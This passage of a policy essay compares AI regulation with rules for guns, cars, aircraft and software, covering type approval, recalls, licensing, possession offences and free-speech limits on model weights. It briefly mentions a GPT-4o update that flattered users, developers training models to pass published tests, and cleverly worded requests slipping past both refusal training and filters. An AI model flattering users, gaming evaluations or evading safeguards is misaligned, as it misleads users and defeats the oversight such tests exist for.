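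Barring someone from AI altogether would be a much harsher penalty than barring them from owning a gun. A convicted burglar can live normally without a pistol, but may need AI to write a job application, study or do an office job. A list of barred people would therefore make sense only for narrow abilities, such as finding security holes in other people's systems. A hacking conviction would be a reasonable ground for listing someone, though the list would miss hackers the police had never caught.

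A developer could hide a different mark in the weights it gives each licensed holder, and use the mark to trace a leaked copy to the holder who leaked it. But police have to find a gun before they can trace it, and after a cyberattack they may never find the attacker's copy of the model. The attacker may also have altered the weights enough to damage the mark.

The freeze on machine guns has kept legal ones scarce, but criminals now use a small device, which some people print at home, to make an ordinary pistol fire automatically. The ATF recovered 814 of these devices between 2012 and 2016, and 5,454 in the next five years. Federal law treats the device itself as a machine gun. An AI law could similarly cover a file made to strip the safeguards from a legal model, but anyone able to fine-tune the model could make another such file.

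### One gun, unlimited copies

Someone who sells a gun no longer has it, and an owner whose gun is stolen can see that it is missing. But a model's weights can be copied, so a person can sell them and still have them, and a developer may not notice a theft. A buyback would achieve very little, since people could take the money and keep a copy. Possession rules therefore suit models held by only a few companies and laboratories, where an inspector can visit and check security.

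Most gun rules also allow wide ownership. American manufacturers made 14.6 million guns in 2021, according to RAND's *How Gun Policies Affect Gun Industry Outcomes*, and federal law bars only a fairly small group from having them. Even Australia, with much stricter rules, lets many farmers and sport shooters keep guns. Governments can accept this because one misused gun does limited damage. A permit law that prevented a fifth of gun murders would save many lives, even though the other four fifths would still happen.

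The same rate of success might be much less useful for a model that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose 50 people would try to cause one, and each had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 99.5 per cent, and a rule that stopped ten of the 50 would reduce it only to 98.5 per cent. If only five people would try, each with a 1 per cent chance, stopping one of them would reduce the risk by nearly a fifth, from 4.9 to 3.9 per cent. Checks that miss some dangerous buyers can therefore still be worthwhile, but only while few people want to cause a catastrophe and the model doesn't make it easy.

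## What do car and aircraft rules show about safety standards and licensed operators?

Road law controls both the product and the person who uses it. A new car has to meet safety standards, and the manufacturer must repair it if a dangerous fault turns up later. The driver needs a licence, which the state can take away. Each car has a registration number that connects it to an owner, so police can trace a driver who hits someone and leaves. Most countries also require the owner to carry insurance, so that a victim gets paid even if the driver has no money.

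Weingroff (2021) explains in *A Moment in Time* that efforts to make US highways safer concentrated on the road and the driver before the 1960s. Congress did not pass a law providing for national vehicle safety standards until 1966.

### Who vouches for the car?

An American carmaker doesn't need the government's permission to sell a new model. Selling a car that doesn't meet federal standards is illegal, but under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the manufacturer itself certifies that the car complies and attaches a permanent label to it.

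The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and checks some of the cars afterwards. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency buys new cars from dealers, so that it tests what a customer would get, and pays independent laboratories to run the tests. If a car fails, the manufacturer can examine it and question the laboratory's staff. The agency then investigates and tells the manufacturer that it expects a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can hold a public hearing and issue a final decision.

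In Europe an authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale, and the manufacturer can then build as many copies as it likes. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, calls the American system "trust-but verify" and the European one "verify-but-trust".

Approval before sale, known as type approval, was not enough by itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) added checks on cars already on the market, after a 2013 assessment found that type approval needed them. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. European authorities had approved these cars, as had the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose approval was needed because US emissions rules, unlike US safety rules, require it before sale. Researchers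 exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the open road.

Self-certification works when a regulator can still act on a fault after finding it. This is possible with a hosted model, so its developer could certify it and an authority could test it at random, using an ordinary customer's account. Once a model's weights are published, the regulator can no longer act on a fault, so only approval before release would be of much use.

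### Did the standards save lives?

In 1966, 5.50 people died in US traffic for every 100 million miles travelled. By 2024 the rate had fallen to 1.19, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). At the 1966 rate, about 181,000 people would have died in 2024 instead of 39,254. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10.

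The law can't account for all of this decline. The rate had already fallen by 77 per cent in the 45 years before 1966, and it fell by 78 per cent in the 58 years after. It had started to rise again in the early 1960s, so perhaps the old methods were becoming less effective, but the totals can't show what would have happened without the standards.

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), a study for NHTSA, tried to separate the effect of changes in cars from other influences on deaths. Researchers at the agency had estimated how much each safety device reduced deaths, mostly by comparing cars built just before and just after a model received it. If 1,000 drivers died in head-on collisions in cars of 1960 design, steering columns that collapse on impact would have saved 12.1 per cent of them, leaving 879 deaths. Lap-and-shoulder belts would have saved 42 per cent of the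 remaining drivers, leaving 510 deaths, and air bags 25.3 per cent of the rest, leaving 381. Kahane worked backwards from recorded deaths. If records show 381 deaths among belted drivers in cars with all three devices, the same crashes in cars of 1960 design would have killed 1,000, so the devices saved 619 lives.

Vehicle safety equipment saved an estimated 613,501 lives across all kinds of crash between 1960 and 2012. By 2012 it had cut an occupant's risk of death by 56 per cent. Safer roads, better medicine, changes in who was driving and other causes together had about as large an effect.

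The figure measures the effect of the technology, which is larger than the effect of the standards. It includes devices that manufacturers fitted voluntarily or before a rule required them, and the effect of state laws that got people to wear seat belts. The method also assumes that most crashes would have happened with or without the technology, so it would largely miss any extra crashes by drivers who felt safer and took more risks.

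### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

Sam Peltzman, the economist who had estimated the cost of the 1962 drug law, made that objection in 1975. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the compulsory devices. Peltzman thought some people would have bought the devices anyway, and that drivers who felt protected took more risks. His figures suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. The result he was most confident of, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate."

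Economists have since tested Peltzman's theory that drivers respond to safety rules by taking more risks. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, reworked the model to allow for deaths involving motorcycles and concluded that the rules had reduced deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, used richer data and found little or no sign of riskier driving. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the safety gains from engineering were much larger. But Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down*, estimated that riskier driving cancelled much of the benefit, though their estimates were imprecise.

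Most of these studies used national or state totals. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) instead studied individual drivers in Washington State. Air bags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on those drivers' collisions or injuries, which suggests the drivers used the extra safety to travel faster.

Research on seat belt laws is less favourable to Peltzman. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) used data from 1983 to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among people in vehicles. If belted drivers had become reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but most versions of the analysis showed no such increase. Peltzman was probably right that some drivers take more risks in safer cars, but wrong that this cancels the whole benefit.

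An official certificate for an AI model might have a similar effect on the companies that use it. If certification halved the chance of an accident on each task, but persuaded companies to give the model twice as many tasks without checking the results, there would be as many accidents as before, and some would harm people outside those companies, like the pedestrians in Peltzman's study.

### How an aircraft gets its certificate

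Aircraft rules are much stricter. The manufacturer of a new airliner applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which covers the design. The two sides settle which rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for any feature the existing rules don't cover. They then agree how the manufacturer will prove that the design meets each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The manufacturer carries out the tests, FAA engineers review the important results, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft before the agency issues the certificate. Certification usually takes five to nine years for an entirely new design.

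The factory needs a further approval showing that it can build identical copies, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate. Airlines and mechanics need certificates too, and the pilot of a large aircraft must qualify on that type. If a fault appears later, the FAA can ground the fleet or order every American operator to repair the fault by a deadline.

A failure that would destroy an airliner must be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers measure how often its parts fail and combine the rates. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and one failing doesn't make the other more likely to fail, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

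An AI developer who multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards in the same way will make the system look far safer than it is if the safeguards tend to fail together. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and put a filter in front of it, but a cleverly worded request may get past both for the same reason.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing were in this scheme, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

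The 737 MAX was a new version of a 1960s aircraft, with larger engines mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made it more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but key FAA staff didn't learn of the change. The FAA also agreed, at Boeing's request, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing wanted to keep training short, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

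In October 2018, a bad sensor reading set off Boeing's MCAS software on a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a repair, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

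Airliners became extremely safe during decades when manufacturers did much of the checking, so delegation doesn't always fail. It failed with the 737 MAX because the FAA didn't know what it was delegating, and because the people acting for it depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve those employees individually and manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS.

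An AI authority would also be tempted to rely on developers' staff, because they know the models best. It would at least need testers whom the developer can't dismiss, and a rule that the developer must send a model back to them if it changes the model after testing. MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, became dangerous through a change that Boeing considered too small to explain properly.

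### Why Amodei chose the aviation regulator

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares today's frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, because the economy depends on all of them and each can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants outsiders to test the models and the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic published a legislative proposal to that effect on the same day, Quartz reported.

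In 2023 and 2024 Amodei thought nobody understood the risks well enough to write good rules, and he favoured making developers disclose their safety practices and test results. Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find security holes convinced him that one of the risks was now real.

Amodei doesn't explain why aviation is a better example to follow than medicine. Elsewhere in the essay he complains that a drug takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory system, but a new airliner can take as long. An AI regulator could copy the FAA's independent tests and its power to ground a fleet, but frontier models become outdated too quickly for its timetable.

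Amodei also expects the comparison with cars and aircraft to stop fitting, perhaps soon. The most powerful systems may come to resemble weapons-usable nuclear material, because they would threaten humanity as a whole. His example is biology, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far worse than a cyberattack. Governments decide who may hold plutonium, track how much there is, and send inspectors to check, rather than certifying it as safe for general sale. The equivalent for AI would be strict rules on who may possess model weights.

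Amodei doesn't propose this yet. He argues that rules should deal with present dangers while preparing for worse ones, but he also points out that Congress can take several years to act and that AI can change completely in that time. Waiting would be less risky if the first law contained the stricter rules and specified what test result would bring them into force.

### A crash test for a model

In one American crash test, a car hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles an hour with dummies in the front seats. Instruments record how sharply each dummy's head slows down, and a score calculated from the readings must not exceed 700. Manufacturers can choose how to meet this limit. Another laboratory repeating the test should get a similar score, and researchers know roughly how a given score relates to the risk of skull injury in people.

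An authority could give an AI model a copy of a hospital's computer network, with a fixed amount of time and computing power, and record how far it breaks in. This would be more like a car's top-speed test than a crash test, because it would measure what the model can do, not how well the developer prevents misuse. For a hosted model, the authority could also pay ten experts to spend 100 hours each trying to bypass the safeguards and get forbidden help. Both tests would produce numbers, but nobody yet knows how to convert them into a chance of real harm.

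Carmakers design cars to do well in the tests they face. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began crashing cars so that only the front corner on the driver's side hit the barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. An AI developer could train a model on a published test much more cheaply than a carmaker can redesign a car, so an authority would have to keep changing its tests and keep some of them secret.

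### Licences, number plates and insurance

A driving test measures whether someone can control a car and knows the rules, not whether they intend to run someone over. That works for cars, because most crashes are accidents, but it makes the driving licence a poor model for stopping criminals from using AI. The United States had about 240 million licensed drivers in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration. A general AI licence would have to be about as easy to get as a driving licence, and most people planning an attack would pass.

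Licensing can also just postpone accidents. Many American states limit when new teenage drivers may drive and whom they may carry. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) found that the strongest of these programmes were associated with 26 per cent fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12 per cent more among 18-year-olds, possibly because the older group had less practice.

A pilot's qualification for one type of aircraft is a better example to follow. A law might require a similar qualification for people who run AI agents that control a power grid, or who test agents with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI's staff were doing before the attack on Hugging Face. There are few such people, they work for known companies, and the main worry is that they will be careless.

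The AI equivalent of a number plate would be an identifier that an agent shows to the websites and companies it deals with, so that a victim could find out who was running it. Criminals would leave the identifier off, much as they use stolen plates, but a bank could refuse to deal with any agent without one.

Compulsory car insurance works partly because insurers see millions of claims and can estimate how much each kind of driver is likely to cost. Insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes. Even for cars the system has gaps, because about one in seven American drivers is uninsured, and many states require only about $25,000 of cover for each injured person.

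### What would it mean to recall a model?

Manufacturers usually start car recalls themselves, though NHTSA can order one (FOX 9, *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*). They write to the registered owners and repair the fault for free. In 2025, 997 recalls covered more than 29 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Many owners never bring the car in, and repairs level off at 75 to 87 per cent of the affected cars, according to figures from Recall Masters, a company that sells recall services (Digital Dealer). At those rates, roughly 4 to 7 million of the vehicles recalled in 2025 would stay unrepaired.

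The provider of a hosted model can do much better, because it can replace the model for every customer at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. But customers may depend on the old version. Suddenly shutting off a hospital's software could be more dangerous than leaving a slightly faulty model running, so a regulator would sometimes do better to order a repair by a deadline. A recall also can't undo what the model has already told people.

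Recalling a model whose weights have been published amounts to little more than asking people to delete their copies. Car owners have a good reason to respond to a recall, since a faulty air bag could injure them, but someone who wants a model's dangerous ability has a good reason to keep it. If 100,000 people had copies and 99 per cent of them complied, 1,000 would still have the model, probably including the people the recall was meant to reach.

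### Learning from accidents

When President Johnson signed the vehicle safety law in September 1966, more than 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads that century. In *Remarks at the Signing*, Johnson (1966) admitted that nobody still knew for certain whether faulty brakes, soft road edges or drunk drivers caused more of the accidents. NHTSA has recorded every fatal crash since 1975, and by the time of Kahane's study its researchers had published 82 evaluations of safety rules and devices using such data.

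Fatal crashes were a terrible way to learn about car safety, but regulators could learn from them because each crash killed only a few people and the rest of the country could study it. Aircraft regulators have learned the same way. The FAA's mistake after the Lion Air crash led to 157 more deaths before regulators corrected it. An AI authority could learn this way from agents that delete a company's files or break into a few servers, but not from a model that helps someone start a pandemic, because the first such pandemic might kill more people than a century of car crashes.

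Aviation can learn about safety problems without waiting for a crash. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, and those who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. AI companies could similarly report close calls in confidence to a body that doesn't punish them. But close calls with AI can be harder to notice than those between aircraft, because a developer may never find out that a customer nearly succeeded in making a weapon.

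## Can the law punish having or supplying software?

Several countries already punish people for supplying certain software, and Britain has passed a law against possessing one kind of AI model. Models still differ from drugs, guns and cars because they are files rather than physical objects, and some American lawyers regard them as a form of speech.

### Britain's ban on an AI tool

Some offenders fine-tune an ordinary image model on abuse images, or on pictures of one child, so that it produces realistic images of child sexual abuse. The images were already illegal in Britain, but the fine-tuned models were not. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* mentions a web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims.

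Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

Prosecutors don't have to show that the holder made an image or planned to. Defendants can escape conviction by proving that they didn't know what the model was and had no cause to suspect it, or that someone sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. The act has exceptions for the intelligence agencies, the media regulator Ofcom and people investigating crime. An internet company that unknowingly stores a customer's model isn't liable if it removes the model promptly after finding out. Ministers can also allow chosen organisations to hold such models for testing.

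Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* in April, but this offence takes effect only on a date that a minister sets. In late August, the official text of the act still listed the offence as not in force, so it had not yet been enforced.

The government says the offence won't criminalise AI developers. An ordinary image model can produce illegal images, but its developer didn't make or adapt it for that purpose.

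A related offence, in force since 29 June 2026, covers tools for making fake intimate images, such as apps that "undress" a person in a photograph. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, making or supplying such a tool can lead to three years in prison, but having one is legal. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the defendant was making or supplying the thing for that use. Defendants have a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using it on anyone who hadn't consented.

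The European Union began enforcing a similar ban on 2 December 2026 through amendments to its AI Act, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against producing such images or child abuse material. A company that sells a general image generator therefore has to consider misuse even if it never intended any. Preventing misuse is harder for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

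### Hacking tools

Britain has had a law on hacking tools for much longer. Under section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which Parliament added in 2006, it is a crime to make or supply a program intending someone to use it for hacking. It is also a crime to supply one believing that such use is likely, or to obtain one in order to hack or to pass it on for hacking. Possession alone is not an offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

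The rule on likely use alarmed the security industry, because people who defend networks use many of the same programs as attackers. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reported that the government published guidance after the industry lobbied it. Under the current guidance for England and Wales, the CPS's *Computer Misuse Act*, prosecutors consider whether the author wrote the program solely for crime, whether companies sell it through legitimate channels, whether many people use it lawfully, and whether the supplier sent it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. A supplier who merely suspects misuse is not guilty. Campaigners for reform were still dissatisfied, as the title of CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* shows.

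Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is very good at finding security holes, and 100,000 people download it. If 1 in 1,000 of them is a criminal, the developer can be almost sure that somebody will use the model for hacking, but the chance that any particular copy belongs to a criminal is only 0.1 per cent. The act doesn't specify which of these probabilities matters. The prosecutors' questions mostly favour the developer because the model has many lawful uses, though publishing it openly counts against the developer.

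Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, which dates from 2007, punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such a crime. The maximum sentence is now two years. Soon after the law took effect, a computer magazine reported Germany's cybersecurity agency to prosecutors because the agency's website linked to a password-cracking program. The prosecutors declined to act. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear complaints from a security company's manager, a university teacher and a computer user, because it thought the law didn't threaten them. The court reasoned that the law covers only programs written or altered for the purpose of crime, not programs that are merely suitable for it.

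Neither country seems to use these laws much. In the 2010s, British prosecutors brought only a few dozen cases a year under the whole Computer Misuse Act. The CPS guidance describes one young man who admitted a section 3A offence along with attacks on the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police. Another, Adam Mudd, wrote a program that floods websites with traffic, used it himself and sold it to others, which led to 1.7 million attacks. In both cases the police acted after the damage was done, although such an offence is meant to let them act earlier.

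### Tools that break copy protection

The best-tested law on supplying software is the United States' Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans making, importing or supplying tools that break the digital locks on films, games and books. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it mainly to break such locks, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller knowingly markets it for breaking them. Simply having such a tool is legal. The Act has exceptions for law enforcement, encryption research, security testing and making programs compatible.

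A copyright owner can win a civil case without proving that the supplier meant to break the law. A criminal conviction requires proof that the supplier acted wilfully and for profit, and carries up to five years in prison for a first offence. In 2001 the FBI arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov, whose employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed restrictions from e-books. The government dropped the case against Sklyarov, and a jury acquitted ElcomSoft in 2002.

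Private companies do most of the enforcing. In 2001 film studios persuaded a federal appeals court to uphold an order against the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. In 2024 the makers of Yuzu, which let people play Nintendo Switch games on a computer, agreed to pay Nintendo $2.4 million and stop distributing it. Copies of both programs stayed online. But the threat of a lawsuit keeps such tools out of ordinary shops and large companies' products, so a casual user is less likely to come across them.

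A general-purpose AI model would pass all three tests. The tests would work better against someone who supplies a program that removes the safeguards from other people's models, or who advertises a fine-tuned model as a hacking tool.

### Why punish possession at all?

Possession offences let the police act before anyone is hurt. They are also easy to prove, because officers who find the forbidden item do not have to show what the holder meant to do with it.

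The criminal-law scholar Markus Dubber thinks this convenience is the problem. His *Policing Possession* (2001) describes possession as a modern replacement for vagrancy, an old offence that let the police remove anyone they considered undesirable. Almost everyone possesses something, and officers can look for it in any search, so they have wide discretion over whom to investigate. About a fifth of the prison and jail sentences that New York courts imposed in 1998 were for possession.

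Andrew Ashworth's *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences* (2011) focused on the person who has only acquired a dangerous thing. That person has not yet harmed anyone, may never intend to, and can still change their mind. Ashworth objected most to offences that require no proof of intent to harm. British courts have applied some of these very strictly. In 2007, for example, they upheld the convictions of two men who had a stun gun they believed was a torch.

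These objections are weaker when almost nobody could have an innocent reason for possessing an item. Someone who knowingly keeps a model fine-tuned to produce abuse images has shown what they want it for. The objections are also weaker when an item is dangerous no matter who has it. An honest person with a vial of smallpox could drop it or lose it to a thief, so a government has good reason to forbid private ownership whatever the owner intends.

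### A student with a downloaded model

Suppose a student in Britain downloads a general-purpose model for help with programming, and researchers later discover that it is very good at finding security holes. The student has committed no crime, because nobody made the model for an illegal purpose and the student didn't obtain it for one. A classmate who downloaded the same file to break into the university's network would be guilty as soon as the download finished. But prosecutors would need evidence of the plan, such as messages to a friend or a record of what the classmate asked the model.

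A law could remove that difficulty by making it a crime to keep the model at all. If 200,000 people had copies and 20 of them were planning an attack, the law would apply to about 10,000 harmless people for every dangerous one. Some of the harmless people wouldn't know they were breaking it. They might have downloaded the model before it was illegal, installed an app that contained it, or kept a fine-tuned version under another name. Legislators could protect such people by requiring proof that they knew what they had and by giving them time to delete it. A deleted file that the owner can't recover should not count as possession. The English Court of Appeal took that view of deleted images in 2006.

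The police couldn't investigate 200,000 people, so they would probably use the law against those they already suspected of something else. This might occasionally stop an attack, but it is also the selective enforcement that Dubber warned about.

The comparison with smallpox doesn't help much once a model is public. Each new holder of the virus gives thieves another place to steal it from, but nobody needs to steal a model they can download. The comparison is much better before publication. If only one company and its cloud provider have the weights, every extra copy adds to the risk of theft, and hardly anyone else could hold one innocently. A possession offence could then apply to a thief, or to an employee who takes a copy home, without threatening ordinary users.

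### Is a file of numbers speech?

In the United States, any of these rules could be challenged under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The main precedents concern encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the early 1990s the government listed encryption software as a weapon, required a licence to export it, and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence.

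In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Snuffle was in source code, the text that programmers write and read. The judges found that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They also found that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. As a result, the 1999 decision is not binding. In 2000 another appeals court also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The *Junger* decision still binds federal courts in Ohio and three other states.

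Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI in *Governing AI R&D*. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because engineers write them in readable programming languages, discuss them and teach them at universities. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, because nobody discusses these trillions of numbers one by one and they are used to instruct a machine rather than to inform a person. They compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a program produces from source code for a computer to run. They read the Bernstein decision as denying protection to object code, though the judges expressly left that question open.

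The case for protecting weights is stronger than this comparison suggests. A digital song is also a list of numbers that nobody reads, and the First Amendment clearly protects music. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the Amendment protects video games, which customers buy as object code. In another case that year, the Court wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and someone might release a fine-tuned model to make a political point.

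The best reply is that a song file always plays the same song, which a person chose to record, while a set of weights contains no particular message until someone asks it a question. Someone can also use the weights to break into a computer.

Opponents of regulation can also appeal to the free-speech rights of people who use models. Mark and Scher accept that text a person produces with a model is probably protected as that person's speech, and that Americans have a right to receive information even from foreign propagandists. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink are not speech. A ban on a widely used model could similarly restrict what people write. But the tax singled out the press, whereas a rule based on a model's hacking ability would apply regardless of its users' opinions. The courts also haven't settled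 whether a chatbot's own words are protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide.

If courts treated model weights as speech, a ban on possessing them would raise a further problem. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that a state can't punish people for keeping obscene films at home, but in 1990 it let states punish the possession of child abuse images because of the harm to children. To ban a model from private homes, a government would have to show a comparably serious harm.

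A court can agree that code is speech and still uphold restrictions on it. In the DVD case, the appeals court agreed that the unlocking program was partly speech but upheld the order against it because of what the program did. In another case cited by Mark and Scher, a program told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and its seller urged them to follow the signals without second-guessing. The court held in 2000 that the government could make the seller register. A human reader is even less necessary when an AI agent acts on its own output.

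### Permission before publication

American courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, an order or rule that stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. One justice wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" before a court could block it, and courts have often used that test since. In 1979 a federal judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

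Mark and Scher expect that a law making AI research secret would face this very demanding test, because algorithms and scientific papers are much closer to ordinary speech than weights are. A law requiring a licence to release a model would be easier to defend. Courts accept some licensing of speech, such as permits for marches, if the authority follows clear criteria, decides quickly and must justify any refusal, and if the applicant can go to court. An agency that could leave an application unanswered for a year would probably lose a legal challenge, however dangerous the model was.

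If a rule targets the content of speech, the government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to. A rule that applies regardless of content has to meet a lower standard. Testing whether a model can take over a computer network looks like regulating conduct, but testing whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon looks more like regulating content, so Mark and Scher advise legislators to prepare for the stricter standard. They find some reassurance in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training, even in peaceful negotiation, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent.

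That precedent gives less support to a ban on publishing weights. The humanitarian group knew it would be working with terrorists, and it remained free to speak about them to anyone else. A developer that publishes weights mostly serves lawful users.

### Who decides which models are illegal?

A criminal law must also be clear enough for people to know what it forbids and for the police to apply it consistently. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. A ban on possessing any model that "poses a serious risk of catastrophe" would require people to make similar guesses about the models on their computers.

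Courts have upheld supply rules with fairly loose wording. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld a town's requirement that shops get a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The justices reasoned that businesses can be expected to find out what the law requires, and that the rule applied only to sellers who acted knowingly. A frontier developer can find out what the law requires more easily than those shops could, because it has lawyers and can ask the regulator.

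The clearest possession rule would be a list of named models, but someone has to keep the list up to date. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add new drugs to the list of controlled substances, which made possessing them a crime. The law allowed this only for imminent hazards to public safety and specified what the Attorney General must consider. An AI law with similar limits could let an agency list a model within weeks.

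No agency has this power now. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency has needed clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance, and since 2024 courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher conclude that neither existing agencies nor the president could set up a general licensing system for AI without a new statute. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to report to the government, but Congress wrote that act to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market. Export law gives the government some power over models that leave the country, though lawyers disagree about whether remote access to a model counts as an export.

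Even with a statute, the agency would have to justify its criteria with evidence and usually seek public comment before adopting them. This can take longer than a model stays at the frontier. Mark and Scher point out that emergency rules and rules on military or foreign affairs can skip the comment period. An agency that relied on these exceptions for every model would invite lawsuits, so Congress would do better to write a fast procedure into the statute.

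### European courts

European law is more open to restricting publication in advance. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are clearly set out in law and necessary for aims such as public safety and preventing crime. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints with particular care but doesn't presume them unlawful. A court would ask whether a ban on publishing a model was proportionate, and whether a milder measure, such as a delay or checks on who could download it, would have been enough.

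The Convention also requires criminal laws to be foreseeable. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling medicines without a licence complained that French law didn't clearly define a medicine. The court upheld the conviction, because people who run a business can take legal advice about its risks. That reasoning would help a government prosecute a company for releasing a dangerous model, but wouldn't help it prosecute a student for keeping a copy.

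## How could a law define a dangerous model?

A rule on dangerous models must make clear which models it covers so that companies can take legal advice about it. Legislators could define these models by the computing power used to build them, what they can do in tests, how many people use them, or how large their developer is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists similar options and adds the cost of development.

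Legislators also have to decide which models they are worried about. Toner and Fist point out that "frontier AI" can mean the most advanced models of the moment, whose abilities nobody fully knows, or every model above some level of risk, however old. The choice determines whether a legal threshold should rise or fall over time.

### The lines now in law

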